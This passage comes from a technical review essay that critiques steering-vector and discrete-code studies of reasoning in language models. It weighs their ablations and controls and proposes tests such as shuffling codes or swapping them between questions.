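The researcher then chooses a layer and a strength on one set of questions and tests the vector on others, which should not have been used to build the codebook. The researcher measures whether the named operation appears more often, whether the model performs it correctly, and whether more answers are right. Accuracy alone is ambiguous. In a small experiment in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, adding each of three supposed reasoning features at twice its maximum activation lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Adding a feature at that strength may disrupt the model regardless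 of what the feature represents.

Averages can also hide failures on individual questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but their effects varied widely. The study attributes this mainly to how the model represents the behaviour, since a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. A steering test may therefore fail only because one direction is not enough to capture the behaviour.

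### A base model with borrowed timing

Venhoff and colleagues trained vectors for their categories and used them to make a base model behave more like its reasoning-trained counterpart. Their hybrid generates text with the base model while the reasoning model processes the same text. At each token, it works as follows:

1. If both models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the SAE assigns the reasoning model's hidden state to one of 5 to 15 categories.
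3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's hidden state, at a strength set by a small trained network, and the base model chooses the token.

The vectors come from 9,794 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Training adjusted them so that the steered base model would predict the reasoning model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed. The SAE was trained on whole sentences, but here it classifies single tokens.

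The main result is the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For instance, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 71.5% on grade-school problems, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model 93.4%, so the hybrid recovered about 88% of the gap. Averaging the published results by type of training gives:

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH questions |
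|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (four models) | 84% | 72% | 74% |
| Distillation (four models) | 12% | 10% | 3% |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | 29% | 14% | 16% |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own correct answers, while distillation trains it to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues summarise recovery as roughly 76% for the models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled models. But the four distilled models average about 8%, and the 11% seems to also include QwQ-32B.

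For the first group, this is good evidence that the vectors can be reused across questions. None of the test questions appeared in training, GSM8K was not among the training sources, and a dozen vectors are too few to store thousands of solutions. However, all three tests are mathematical, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their categories lean towards mathematics, so the results don't show that a vector works equally well in law or biology.

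They also removed parts of the method for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. These are the shares of the gap recovered, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500:

| Version | 1.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | about 77% | about 77% |
| Random category at each steered token | 20–28% | 20–28% |
| Random vectors of equal length | −28% | −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% | −1% |
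| Steering at random positions | −8% | 28% |

The hybrid loses most of its gain when steered with another category's vector, so the vectors are not interchangeable. Random vectors did worse than no steering, so part of the gap between 77% and −28% comes from the harm they did. They did less harm when the category was also chosen at random. The choice of category should matter little when the directions are meaningless, so this difference may mostly reflect chance in which vectors were drawn or what strengths were applied.

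The disagreement gate contributes a lot of information because it marks every point where the base model is about to depart from what the reasoning model would write, including points where it is about to write a wrong digit. Adding a trained vector there may correct the digit without introducing any new operation. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied to about 5% to 12% of tokens in the hybrids that recover most of the gap, carry too little information to determine the answers. But steering 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution involves 60 choices of vector. If there are ten vectors, those choices can carry up to about 200 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The vectors are unlikely to encode answers this way, but the amount of information doesn't rule it out.

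Two further controls would show how much the functional categories contribute. One would keep the gate but train a single vector for all disagreements. The other would train vectors for arbitrary groups of tokens, such as groups based on the subject of the question. If either recovered nearly as much of the gap as the category-specific vectors, the functional categories would explain little of the recovery.

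A better prompt might also close part of the gap. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning model was also told to reason step by step. Prompting with only the question seems to leave some of the base models' ability unused, since the 32-billion-parameter model scored 69.5% on GSM8K and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.5%. None of the four ablations tests a base model with the step-by-step instruction.

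Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation adds new operations. Their argument assumes that the taxonomies are equally good for both kinds of model, so that only the vectors can explain the difference. But they rescaled the taxonomy scores within each model, so the scores are unsuitable for comparing models. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model on MATH500, the SAE assigned 82% of the hybrid's steered tokens to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers". The hybrid therefore had in effect two vectors, and "Problem Restatement" is an implausible label for most of a solution. The model's low recovery may reflect poor categories. It may also reflect how the vectors were trained, a possibility that Venhoff and colleagues mention.

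They report accuracies and one worked example of a steered solution that checks its own estimate. They don't report how often adding the vector for an operation makes that operation appear, which is the main gap for the use claim about codes.

### Clusters of tokens in the travelling salesperson problem

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) measured that in *AlgoTrace*. Their main task is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They used k-means to sort the hidden states of single tokens at layer 17 of Phi-4 into 50 clusters. They labelled some clusters by hand, and GPT-4o labelled them all from 50 sample tokens per cluster, each with 15 tokens of context on either side. Of the 46 clusters that occurred often enough to keep, eight seemed to reflect punctuation or notation instead of operations.

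Lippl and colleagues made a vector for each cluster they tested by averaging the outputs of 35 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, over the cluster's tokens in 100 responses. They added this vector to Phi-4 as it generated new responses and measured a behaviour that matched the cluster's label. For example, the nearest-neighbour vector should produce more routes that always go to the closest unvisited city.

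Every behaviour responded most strongly to a vector with a relevant label, which is encouraging. But these are the largest effects over six layers and several strengths, so they are optimistic. Lippl and colleagues deserve credit for also publishing the results at one fixed layer and strength, along with two tests of whether the vectors merely make certain words more likely. The first test adds the vector just before the model's output, where it can only change the odds of the next token. The second replaces it with a vector rebuilt from the 100 tokens it favours most:

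| Vector and measured behaviour | Largest effect | Added just before output | Rebuilt from 100 tokens | Fixed layer and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour: share of such routes | +56.1% | +22.9% | +21.1% | +0.7% |
| New path: number of distinct routes | +143.9% | +70.0% | +62.0% | +58.4% |
| Distance: tokens before the first sum | −86.5% | −41.7% | −71.9% | −85.9% |
| Final answer: tokens before the answer | −81.5% | −18.0% | −16.2% | −60.5% |
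| Verification: number of checking words | +706.5% | +190.2% | +71.7% | −26.1% |

(The third column is the difference between two published figures.)

The distance and final-answer vectors work well at the fixed setting. The final-answer vector also led the model to give, earlier in its output, answers that a program could read and that contained a valid route, so it did more than produce the answer tag. Changing word probabilities directly reproduces around half of the effect for new paths and distances, which suggests that wording accounts for a good part of it.

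The verification result is the weakest, although it looks the most impressive. Lippl and colleagues write that every vector except nearest neighbour reliably produces its behaviour at the fixed setting, but at that setting the verification vector reduced the number of checking words. Another setting raised the number of checking words by 706.5%, but the number of distinct valid routes fell by 97.7% and the first distance calculation came 280% later. The model was writing about verification while doing almost none of the arithmetic needed to compare routes.

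They also took four vectors from AIME, a mathematics competition, and added them to Phi-4 on the travelling salesperson problem. The increases were small but statistically significant:

| Operation behind the AIME vector | Increase in distinct routes | Increase in nearest-neighbour routes |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying | 1.29 | 6.2% |
| Planning the final answer | 1.18 | 2.8% |
| Solving an equation | 1.13 | 3.7% |
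| Reasoning about space | 0.97 | 6.1% |

Lippl and colleagues do not state the units, but these are presumably extra routes per response and percentage points. They take the increases as evidence that the operations transfer between tasks. However, all four vectors had much the same effect, even though solving an equation, planning an answer and verifying are different operations. There is no obvious reason why planning the final answer should produce more routes. A general push towards longer or more careful work would explain the pattern as well as four reusable functions would. Testing random vectors would help to decide between these explanations, but they report no such test for this experiment.

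In another experiment in the same study, Lippl and colleagues made one vector from a simple task of naming the first node of a path and another from naming the last node. They added each to Phi-4 just after it had written a route in the travelling salesperson problem. The first-node vector made the model mention the first city more often but not the last, and the last-node vector did the reverse. This is convincing transfer because each vector had its own predicted effect in an unfamiliar setting. However, the vectors came from tasks designed for the purpose rather than from clusters, so the result suggests that the model has reusable operations but doesn't show that k-means finds them.

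### When one word is enough

A vector can improve a model's reasoning just by changing how the solution begins. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single vector at one layer of an otherwise unchanged model. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector closed more than half of the gap to full training, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the solution, as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" after each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. In a Llama model, the vector made "Step" more likely instead.

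No later layer processes a vector added at the last layer, so it can affect only the choice of the next token. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors added at earlier layers shifted the final hidden states differently, so those vectors may work in other ways. But they can also end up promoting particular words after the later layers have processed them. Testing a vector by adding it just before the output, as in *AlgoTrace*, therefore can't rule out every effect of wording.

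This matters for the study that comes closest to steering with codes over reasoning steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, split the solutions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 500 mathematics questions at line breaks. They took the hidden state at each break as the step vector and trained an SAE with 2,048 features. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. Zhang and colleagues averaged the features specific to reflection into one vector w of length 1 and changed the hidden state h at the end of every step:

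h′ = h − α w(wᵀh)

The product wᵀh measures how far h extends along w, so α = 1 removes that component and α = −1 doubles it. By this formula, reflection should fall as α rises, but the published counts rise. The paper seems to have switched the sign, since its worked example adds the component to increase reflection. Read that way, the numbers of reflection steps on AIME 2025 are:

| Component along the reflection vector | Reflection steps |
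|---|---|
| Reversed, at half size | 58.6 |
| Removed | 73.6 |
| Unchanged | 90.5 |
| Doubled | 131.0 |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 166.9 |

The steady trend shows that the vector affects the output. But with the component removed completely, 81% of the reflection steps remain, so the model does most of its reflecting without it. The counts also depend on length. In the paper's example, the solution with more reflection is also longer, and a solution 45% longer would contain 45% more reflection steps even if their share stayed the same.

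More importantly, these vectors act on the last layer, and only at the end of a step, so they can directly change only the first token of the next step. Making "Wait" more likely there would be enough to produce the whole result, because a model that has written "Wait" will usually continue with something that looks like reflection. The labels don't help distinguish writing "Wait" from actually reflecting. When Zhang and colleagues compared several language-model judges with a keyword list that includes "Wait", "verify" and "make sure", every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps.

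The same vectors also worked on other subjects. On a set of difficult science questions, the average number of reflection steps rose from 53.2 to 62.8 or fell to 45.4, depending on the direction of steering. On logic and commonsense questions, it rose from 35.6 to 51.0 or fell to 26.0. The effect does generalise across domains, as Zhang and colleagues say, but the vectors may only change how often the model writes words like "Wait", which it can do in any domain.

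Zhang and colleagues also searched for a vector that makes the model more certain of its next token. On AIME 2025, the vector cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one question out of 30. With so few questions, a real loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed, but the result fits the suspicion that many of the deleted reflections were not helping. Zhang and colleagues say the intervention changes the model's reasoning style, which is a weaker claim than saying it changes which operations the model performs.

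### Controls that separate an operation from its style

Steering with random vectors of equal length shows how much any push of that size changes the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers how language models continue stories, a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The intended directions had much larger effects, but comparing them only with the unsteered model would have given a misleading estimate of those effects.

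One random vector is too few, since another might behave differently. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) uses between 5 and 20 random vectors and calculates the p-value as for shuffled codes, with random vectors in place of shuffles. The p-value can't fall below 1/6 with five random vectors, and reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19.

Another code's vector is a harder comparison, because it also comes from real reasoning and may make the model write just as carefully. The addition vector should produce more additions than the checking vector does, and the checking vector should produce more checks. To test whether the checking vector contains the topic of its source questions, one can build it from law questions only and use it on arithmetic. If the arithmetic solutions begin to mention courts and contracts, it does. If the law-built vector produces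 as many correct checks as one built from arithmetic, the function has transferred.

The control that these studies most need is a prompt that inserts the cue word without any steering. Suppose we give a model 100 unfinished solutions to problems like the one about coats, each with a planted error such as "$40 + $30 = $80", and let it continue. Here are some invented results:

| Change | Writes a checking phrase | Recalculates the sum | Corrects the error |
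|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Random vectors (average of 20) | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Addition vector | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| "Let me check" inserted | 100 | 55 | 40 |
| Checking vector | 70 | 58 | 41 |
| Checking vector, with checking phrases blocked | 0 | 35 | 26 |

The checking vector corrects far more errors than the random vectors or the addition vector, so its effect is specific. But inserting three words corrects almost as many errors as the checking vector, so the first five rows are consistent with a vector that only makes the model write "Let me check". In the last row, the researcher prevents the model from writing any phrase on a list of checking phrases, and the steered model still corrects 26 errors, compared with 6 without steering. If the list was long enough to catch the synonyms, the vector in this example does more than supply the phrase.

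## Models trained to reason in codes

Steering adds a code's vector to a model that never learned the code. Another way to test the use claim is to train a model to write codes in place of its reasoning text and check whether its answers depend on them. For the coat problem, such a model might write a code for addition, a code for multiplication and then "$140". If the codes serve the same function as the text they replace, changing them should change the answer. But a model can learn to write sensible codes and still get the answer directly from the question.

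This approach partly grew out of attempts to make networks easier to read. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman built the hidden states of language models from a few codebook vectors. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) lists it among several works that suggest, mostly from qualitative evidence, that individual codes are interpretable. Also in 2023, Wang, Caccia and colleagues clustered reasoning steps and trained models to write each step's cluster label, called a planning token, before the step. Accuracy on math word problems rose, but the models still wrote out all their reasoning. In *Token Assorted* (2025), Su, Zhu and colleagues replaced the opening part of the reasoning with codes. According to Lee and colleagues, this showed that a model can learn such a vocabulary. Several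 systems from 2026, including CIRF, replace the whole reasoning text.

### CIRF with better and worse codes

CIRF's model writes one code per step, followed by the step's result if a later step needs it. In the coat problem, it would write the addition code, "$70", the multiplication code and the answer. Another language model extracts these results from the original solutions and keeps them as short as possible.

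Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on codes from four kinds of step vector. MultiArith and SVAMP, like GSM8K, consist of arithmetic word problems. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Step vectors | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | Commonsense | Coin flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.3 | 79.6 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 68.4 |
| Uncentred | 42.1 | 92.9 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 79.3 | 76.2 |
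| Minus the question's embedding | 69.0 | 96.8 | 82.7 | 87.3 | 81.8 | 83.5 |
| Mean-centred | 71.2 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 84.4 |

Mean-centring raised the average by 8.2 points over uncentred vectors. GSM8K accounts for 71% of that gain, while SVAMP and the commonsense questions improved by two points or less. Lee and colleagues do not report repeated training runs for this comparison, so the 0.9-point difference between the last two rows is hard to interpret.

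The first row would be the most informative if it were clear what "random" means. Lee and colleagues describe it only as "random embeddings". The same six numbers appear in a second ablation, where the label is a random start for the codebook and random starting vectors for the new tokens in the model's vocabulary:

| Codebook starts from | New tokens start from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
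| Sinkhorn balancing | codebook vectors | 84.4% |
| Random codes | codebook vectors | 83.9% |
| Sinkhorn balancing | random vectors | 82.7% |
| Random codes | random vectors | 68.4% |

Starting the codebook at random lowers the score by 0.5 points, and starting the token vectors at random lowers it by 1.7. If the last row only combined these two changes, the drop should be about 2 points, but it is 16. The codes in that row therefore probably had little to do with the steps, either because the codebook was untrained or because the steps were assigned random codes.

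Even then, 68.4% would not be a fair baseline for meaningless codes. A model can't predict random codes from the question, so training on them adds noise to every solution, which could hurt accuracy more than leaving the codes out. A comparison with a related system makes this plausible. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning scored 27.4% on GSM8K, 69.4% on SVAMP and 86.3% on MultiArith. With random codes, CIRF scores only slightly higher on the first two and lower on the third, although its model is twice as large and presumably still wrote intermediate results. The training data also differed, so the comparison is rough.

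The key control is to shuffle the real codes between steps, which keeps each code's frequency but breaks its link to the step. Lee and colleagues report no such test. The best version would shuffle codes only among steps at the same position in the same data set, so that they still reflect both. If a model trained on these shuffled codes also reached 84%, the operations would not explain CIRF's accuracy.

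Without that test, the comparison between uncentred and mean-centred codes is the best evidence that the choice of code matters. Both versions presumably write the same results, and uncentred codes should be easy to predict because they depend more on the question. The similarity of the uncentred codes' vectors doesn't seem to matter either, since subtracting the question's embedding made the vectors even more alike, yet GSM8K accuracy rose from 42.1% to 69.0%. So the model learns more from some assignments of codes to steps than from others. The better assignment could reflect functions, but it could also reflect position, since mean-centred codes are different for nearly every step of a solution and could help the model track which step it is on.

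The effect of codebook size is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues suggest that accuracy peaks at a moderate size because small codebooks merge operations and large ones split them. But each code also occurs less often in the training data as the codebook grows, from an average of about 5,400 times with 32 codes to about 84 with 2,048. That alone could lower accuracy, whatever the codes stand for.

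### How much the written results contribute

CIRF also has versions that write fewer results. To decide which results to drop, Lee and colleagues use a trained CIRF model to find the result whose removal raises the training loss least, remove it, and repeat until the next removal would raise the loss by more than a threshold. A higher threshold removes more results. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

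| Task | All results | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.2% | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| MultiArith | 97.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| SVAMP | 83.3% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Commonsense | 87.0% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| Coin flips | 83.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Average | 84.4% | 78.0% | 75.6% |

In the coin task, each question says who flips a coin and who doesn't, and asks whether it is still heads up. The answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, so a codebook with one code for "flips" and another for "does not flip" would contain all the information needed. But with most of the written results removed, accuracy is only 12 points above guessing. Either the codes do not separate flipping from not flipping, or the model can't count the flips. In the full version, the written results presumably keep track of which side is up.

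On GSM8K, removing the results lowers accuracy by up to 16.5 points, so correct answers there also depend substantially on the results. On the commonsense questions, removing them does not lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues say that codes without results are enough for a correct answer in more than 70% of examples. But some of those questions may need neither codes nor results, since Qwen3-8B, before any fine-tuning, answers 77.7% of the commonsense questions correctly when told to give only the answer.

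Lee and colleagues don't report a version fine-tuned to write intermediate results, such as "$70", without codes, or one fine-tuned to write only the answer. These versions would separate the effect of the codes from the effect of the results. The first is especially important because the other systems they compare with CIRF on speed and accuracy mostly reason in hidden vectors or placeholder tokens and don't write intermediate results. CIRF's full version scores 71.2% on GSM8K, while CODI, one of the strongest of those systems, scores 33.0%, but the gap combines both effects. With most intermediate results removed, CIRF still scores 54.7%, so the results don't explain the whole gap.

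### Informative codes that the answer ignores

Training several models on different codes, as Lee and colleagues did, can't show whether a trained model uses the codes it generates. Testing that requires changing the codes while the model runs. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CALR* for three systems, one of which, Chang and colleagues' DLR, reasons in discrete codes.

DLR renders each written solution as an image, compresses the image into a sequence of vectors and quantises the vectors into codes. A decoder learns to recover the original text from the whole sequence of codes. A language model then learns to write the codes, followed by the answer. Both studies describe this reasoning as visual, but the test problems, from GSM8K, are ordinary text. Each code stands for a compressed piece of an image, so it need not match one reasoning step.

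Wei and colleagues let each system generate its codes or vectors for 300 problems, and then changed what the model received when it came to answer:

| Change before answering | DLR (discrete codes) | RoT (continuous vectors) | CALR (continuous vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 43% | 64.3% |
| Swap in another problem's | 53% | 42% | 1.4% |
| Use one fixed sequence for all problems | 53% | 43% | 1.1% |
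| Replace with random vectors of equal length | 52% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Delete | 51% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Keep them but remove the question | 1% | 2% | 61.9% |

None of the four changes to DLR's codes made much difference, while removing the question made the system useless. Even so, a decoder given only the codes recovered on average 53% of the arithmetic steps in the problem's reference solution, compared with 13% of the steps in another problem's solution. Researchers who only decoded or labelled the codes would have found that they matched the reasoning well, and could easily have concluded that the model reasons in codes.

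The swap changed 7% of DLR's answers, so the codes have some effect. Wei and colleagues tested their own reproduction of DLR, which scored 53% on this sample but 44% in another of their evaluations, and compared it with their own system. They did not run these tests on the version of DLR that is trained further with reinforcement learning. Still, the results are too lopsided for a few points of sampling error to matter.

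DLR still reaches 51% without its codes. In the same study, a model fine-tuned to answer directly, without codes or reasoning, reaches only 26.2% on the full set of GSM8K test problems. The two models differ in more than the codes, but one explanation is that learning to predict the codes improves the model's weights, so it no longer needs to write them. Similarly, part of CIRF's gain from centring could come from better codes improving training, even if the finished model does not use them.

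Wei and colleagues argue that such systems can learn to ignore their codes because the model sees the question when it answers during training, so it can reduce its error without using the codes. Their system, CALR, avoids this by training its intermediate vectors through a second reader that cannot see the question. As a result, CALR's answers depend almost entirely on the vectors, and it can still answer when the question is removed.

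Studies of other systems with continuous vectors differ on whether answers depend on the intermediate states. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images. For each system, at least one way of replacing the states with uninformative ones left accuracy roughly unchanged. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used short sequential problems and swapped in states from a different problem. Swapping at the start of the hidden reasoning produced the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases, but swapping five positions later did so in only 0.5%. A system can depend on its intermediate states at some positions and ignore them at others, so an average over all positions could miss the dependence.

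### Four tests for a model that writes codes

The tests are easy to apply to any model that writes codes. Let the model write its codes as usual, change them before it continues, and compare its answers with the unchanged run:

| Test | What stays the same | A large drop suggests that the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the codes | the question | having codes at all |
| Hold them constant | the number of codes | codes that differ between questions |
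| Swap them between questions | a realistic sequence of codes | codes that fit this question |
| Shuffle them between steps | how common each code is | which code goes with which step |

Testing codes only by deleting them can mislead. RoT collapses without its vectors but works equally well with vectors from any other problem, so it needs only familiar-looking input at those positions. Unfamiliar input can also break a model for unrelated reasons. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that setting one model's hidden reasoning vectors close to zero caused a dramatic decline in performance because the model began to repeat itself. Swapping and shuffling use familiar codes, so they are less likely to cause such failures. Swapped sequences should be the same length, since harder questions tend to have longer sequences in CIRF.

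The constant test matters because a code gives a model both a label and an extra position at which to compute. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduces codes as new tokens with no meaning, and the first round of training pairs each written solution with random codes. The model can see the written solution while it processes the codes, but only the question and the codes when it answers. The hidden states at the code positions can therefore pass on information about the solution whichever codes are used. Later rounds train the model to write codes from the question alone. The finished model uses up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens with comparable performance. Code frequencies follow a power law, which Ramji and colleagues take as a sign of meaningful concepts and reuse, but a model that favoured some codes for no particular reason would also use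 them unequally. Holding the codes constant would show how much the choice of code contributes.

A test of a system like CIRF has to change codes and results separately. Suppose the model attempts the coat problem twice, first with the coat problem's codes but the results "$4" and "$7" from the banana problem, then with the coat problem's results but the banana problem's codes. If the answer goes wrong only when the results are swapped, the model is not using the codes to solve the problem. The researcher should also count changed answers, because accuracy can stay the same while some answers become right and others wrong.

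Lower accuracy still doesn't show that a code stands for a particular operation. A better test is to swap one code for another and check whether the answer changes as predicted. After the model has written the addition code and "$70", one could replace the multiplication code that follows with the addition code and let the model finish. If the codes stand for operations, the model should add the number of sons, 2, to 70 and answer 72 instead of 140. A random replacement code should produce 72 much less often.

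Wei and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on CALR's continuous vectors. They replaced the second of four blocks of vectors with a block from a problem that had a different first intermediate value but the same final answer, then regenerated the last two blocks. They had calculated in advance the answer the new value should lead to. The model gave that answer in 75% and 80% of cases on two sets of 120 problems. When they replaced the block without regenerating the later ones, the model gave that answer in only 0.8% of cases. A test of codes therefore has to let the model regenerate everything after the change.

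### Codes that work without naming operations

Another way to make sure that a model uses its codes is to give it no other source of information about the rule it must apply. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained two small networks, a speaker and an executor, to cooperate on puzzles with coloured grids. Each rule consists of one to three operations, such as rotating the grid or changing a colour. The speaker sees a few examples of the rule and writes eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The executor sees only these symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the rule to that grid.

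On three-step rules that were not in the training data, the executor produced the whole grid correctly in 19.1% of episodes. Accuracy was 19.2% when the speaker sent continuous vectors instead of symbols, so restricting messages to discrete symbols barely reduced it, but the discrete and continuous versions both failed about four-fifths of the time. The 19.1% result depended on using the executor's errors to help train the speaker. Accuracy fell to 15.8% when the speaker learned only from a reward for success. When the speaker had to learn to read the grids and write symbols at the same time, the two discrete versions reached 7.7% and 1.7%.

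The executor depends on the symbols, since it got almost none of its grids right when given a message from another episode. Capone also ran the shuffle control that is missing for CIRF. New executors trained on messages from a speaker that had already been trained solved 15% of the new three-step rules, but only 0.4% when the messages were in shuffled order during training.

Many of the rules held out to test generalisation were equivalent to training rules. Capone had held out 212 pairs of operations, but two successive rotations, for example, may have the same effect as a single rotation in the training set. Training also rotated, reflected and recoloured every example, which created further duplicates. A search that allowed for these changes found that only 6 of the 212 pairs differed in effect from every training rule. Of the 300 held-out three-step rules, 100 were new, so Capone tested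 generalisation on those. Word problems can have similar duplicates. A held-out question about bus tickets may be the coat problem with different nouns and numbers, and a model could give it the right codes without having learned anything reusable. Where problems come with programs, comparing the programs would reveal such duplicates.

The messages work for new combinations, but they are not built from reusable names. If one symbol sequence meant "rotate", it should reappear in the message for "rotate, then recolour". The message for a pair of operations contained the name of one of them in only 2% of cases when the speaker learned from the executor's errors and 4% when it learned from reward, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Passing a swap test and working on new combinations therefore do not show that single codes stand for single functions.

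Eaton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about IRIS, a program that learns to play a survival game. IRIS turns each picture of the game into codes from a codebook of 512 and uses them to predict what will happen next. The researchers used heat maps to find the parts of the picture linked to each code, cut those parts out, and compared them. For most codes, the cut-outs were hardly more alike than ones chosen at random. Only a handful of codes consistently marked something recognisable, such as stone, grass or water.

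The method may have missed some meaningful codes. About 90% of the heat maps were empty, and Eaton and colleagues had to discard them. They also measured similarity with a network trained on photographs, which may be unreliable for small pieces of game graphics. Because the results come from one program in one game, they can show that discrete codes are not automatically interpretable, but not that interpretable codes are rare.

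They say this happens because IRIS learns to rebuild the whole picture from all its codes together, so nothing forces it to keep one object in one code. CIRF's quantiser is less likely to have this problem because it has to approximate each step's vector with a single code. In DLR, the decoder recovers the text from the whole sequence of codes, so the information about one addition can be spread over several codes, none of which means "add".
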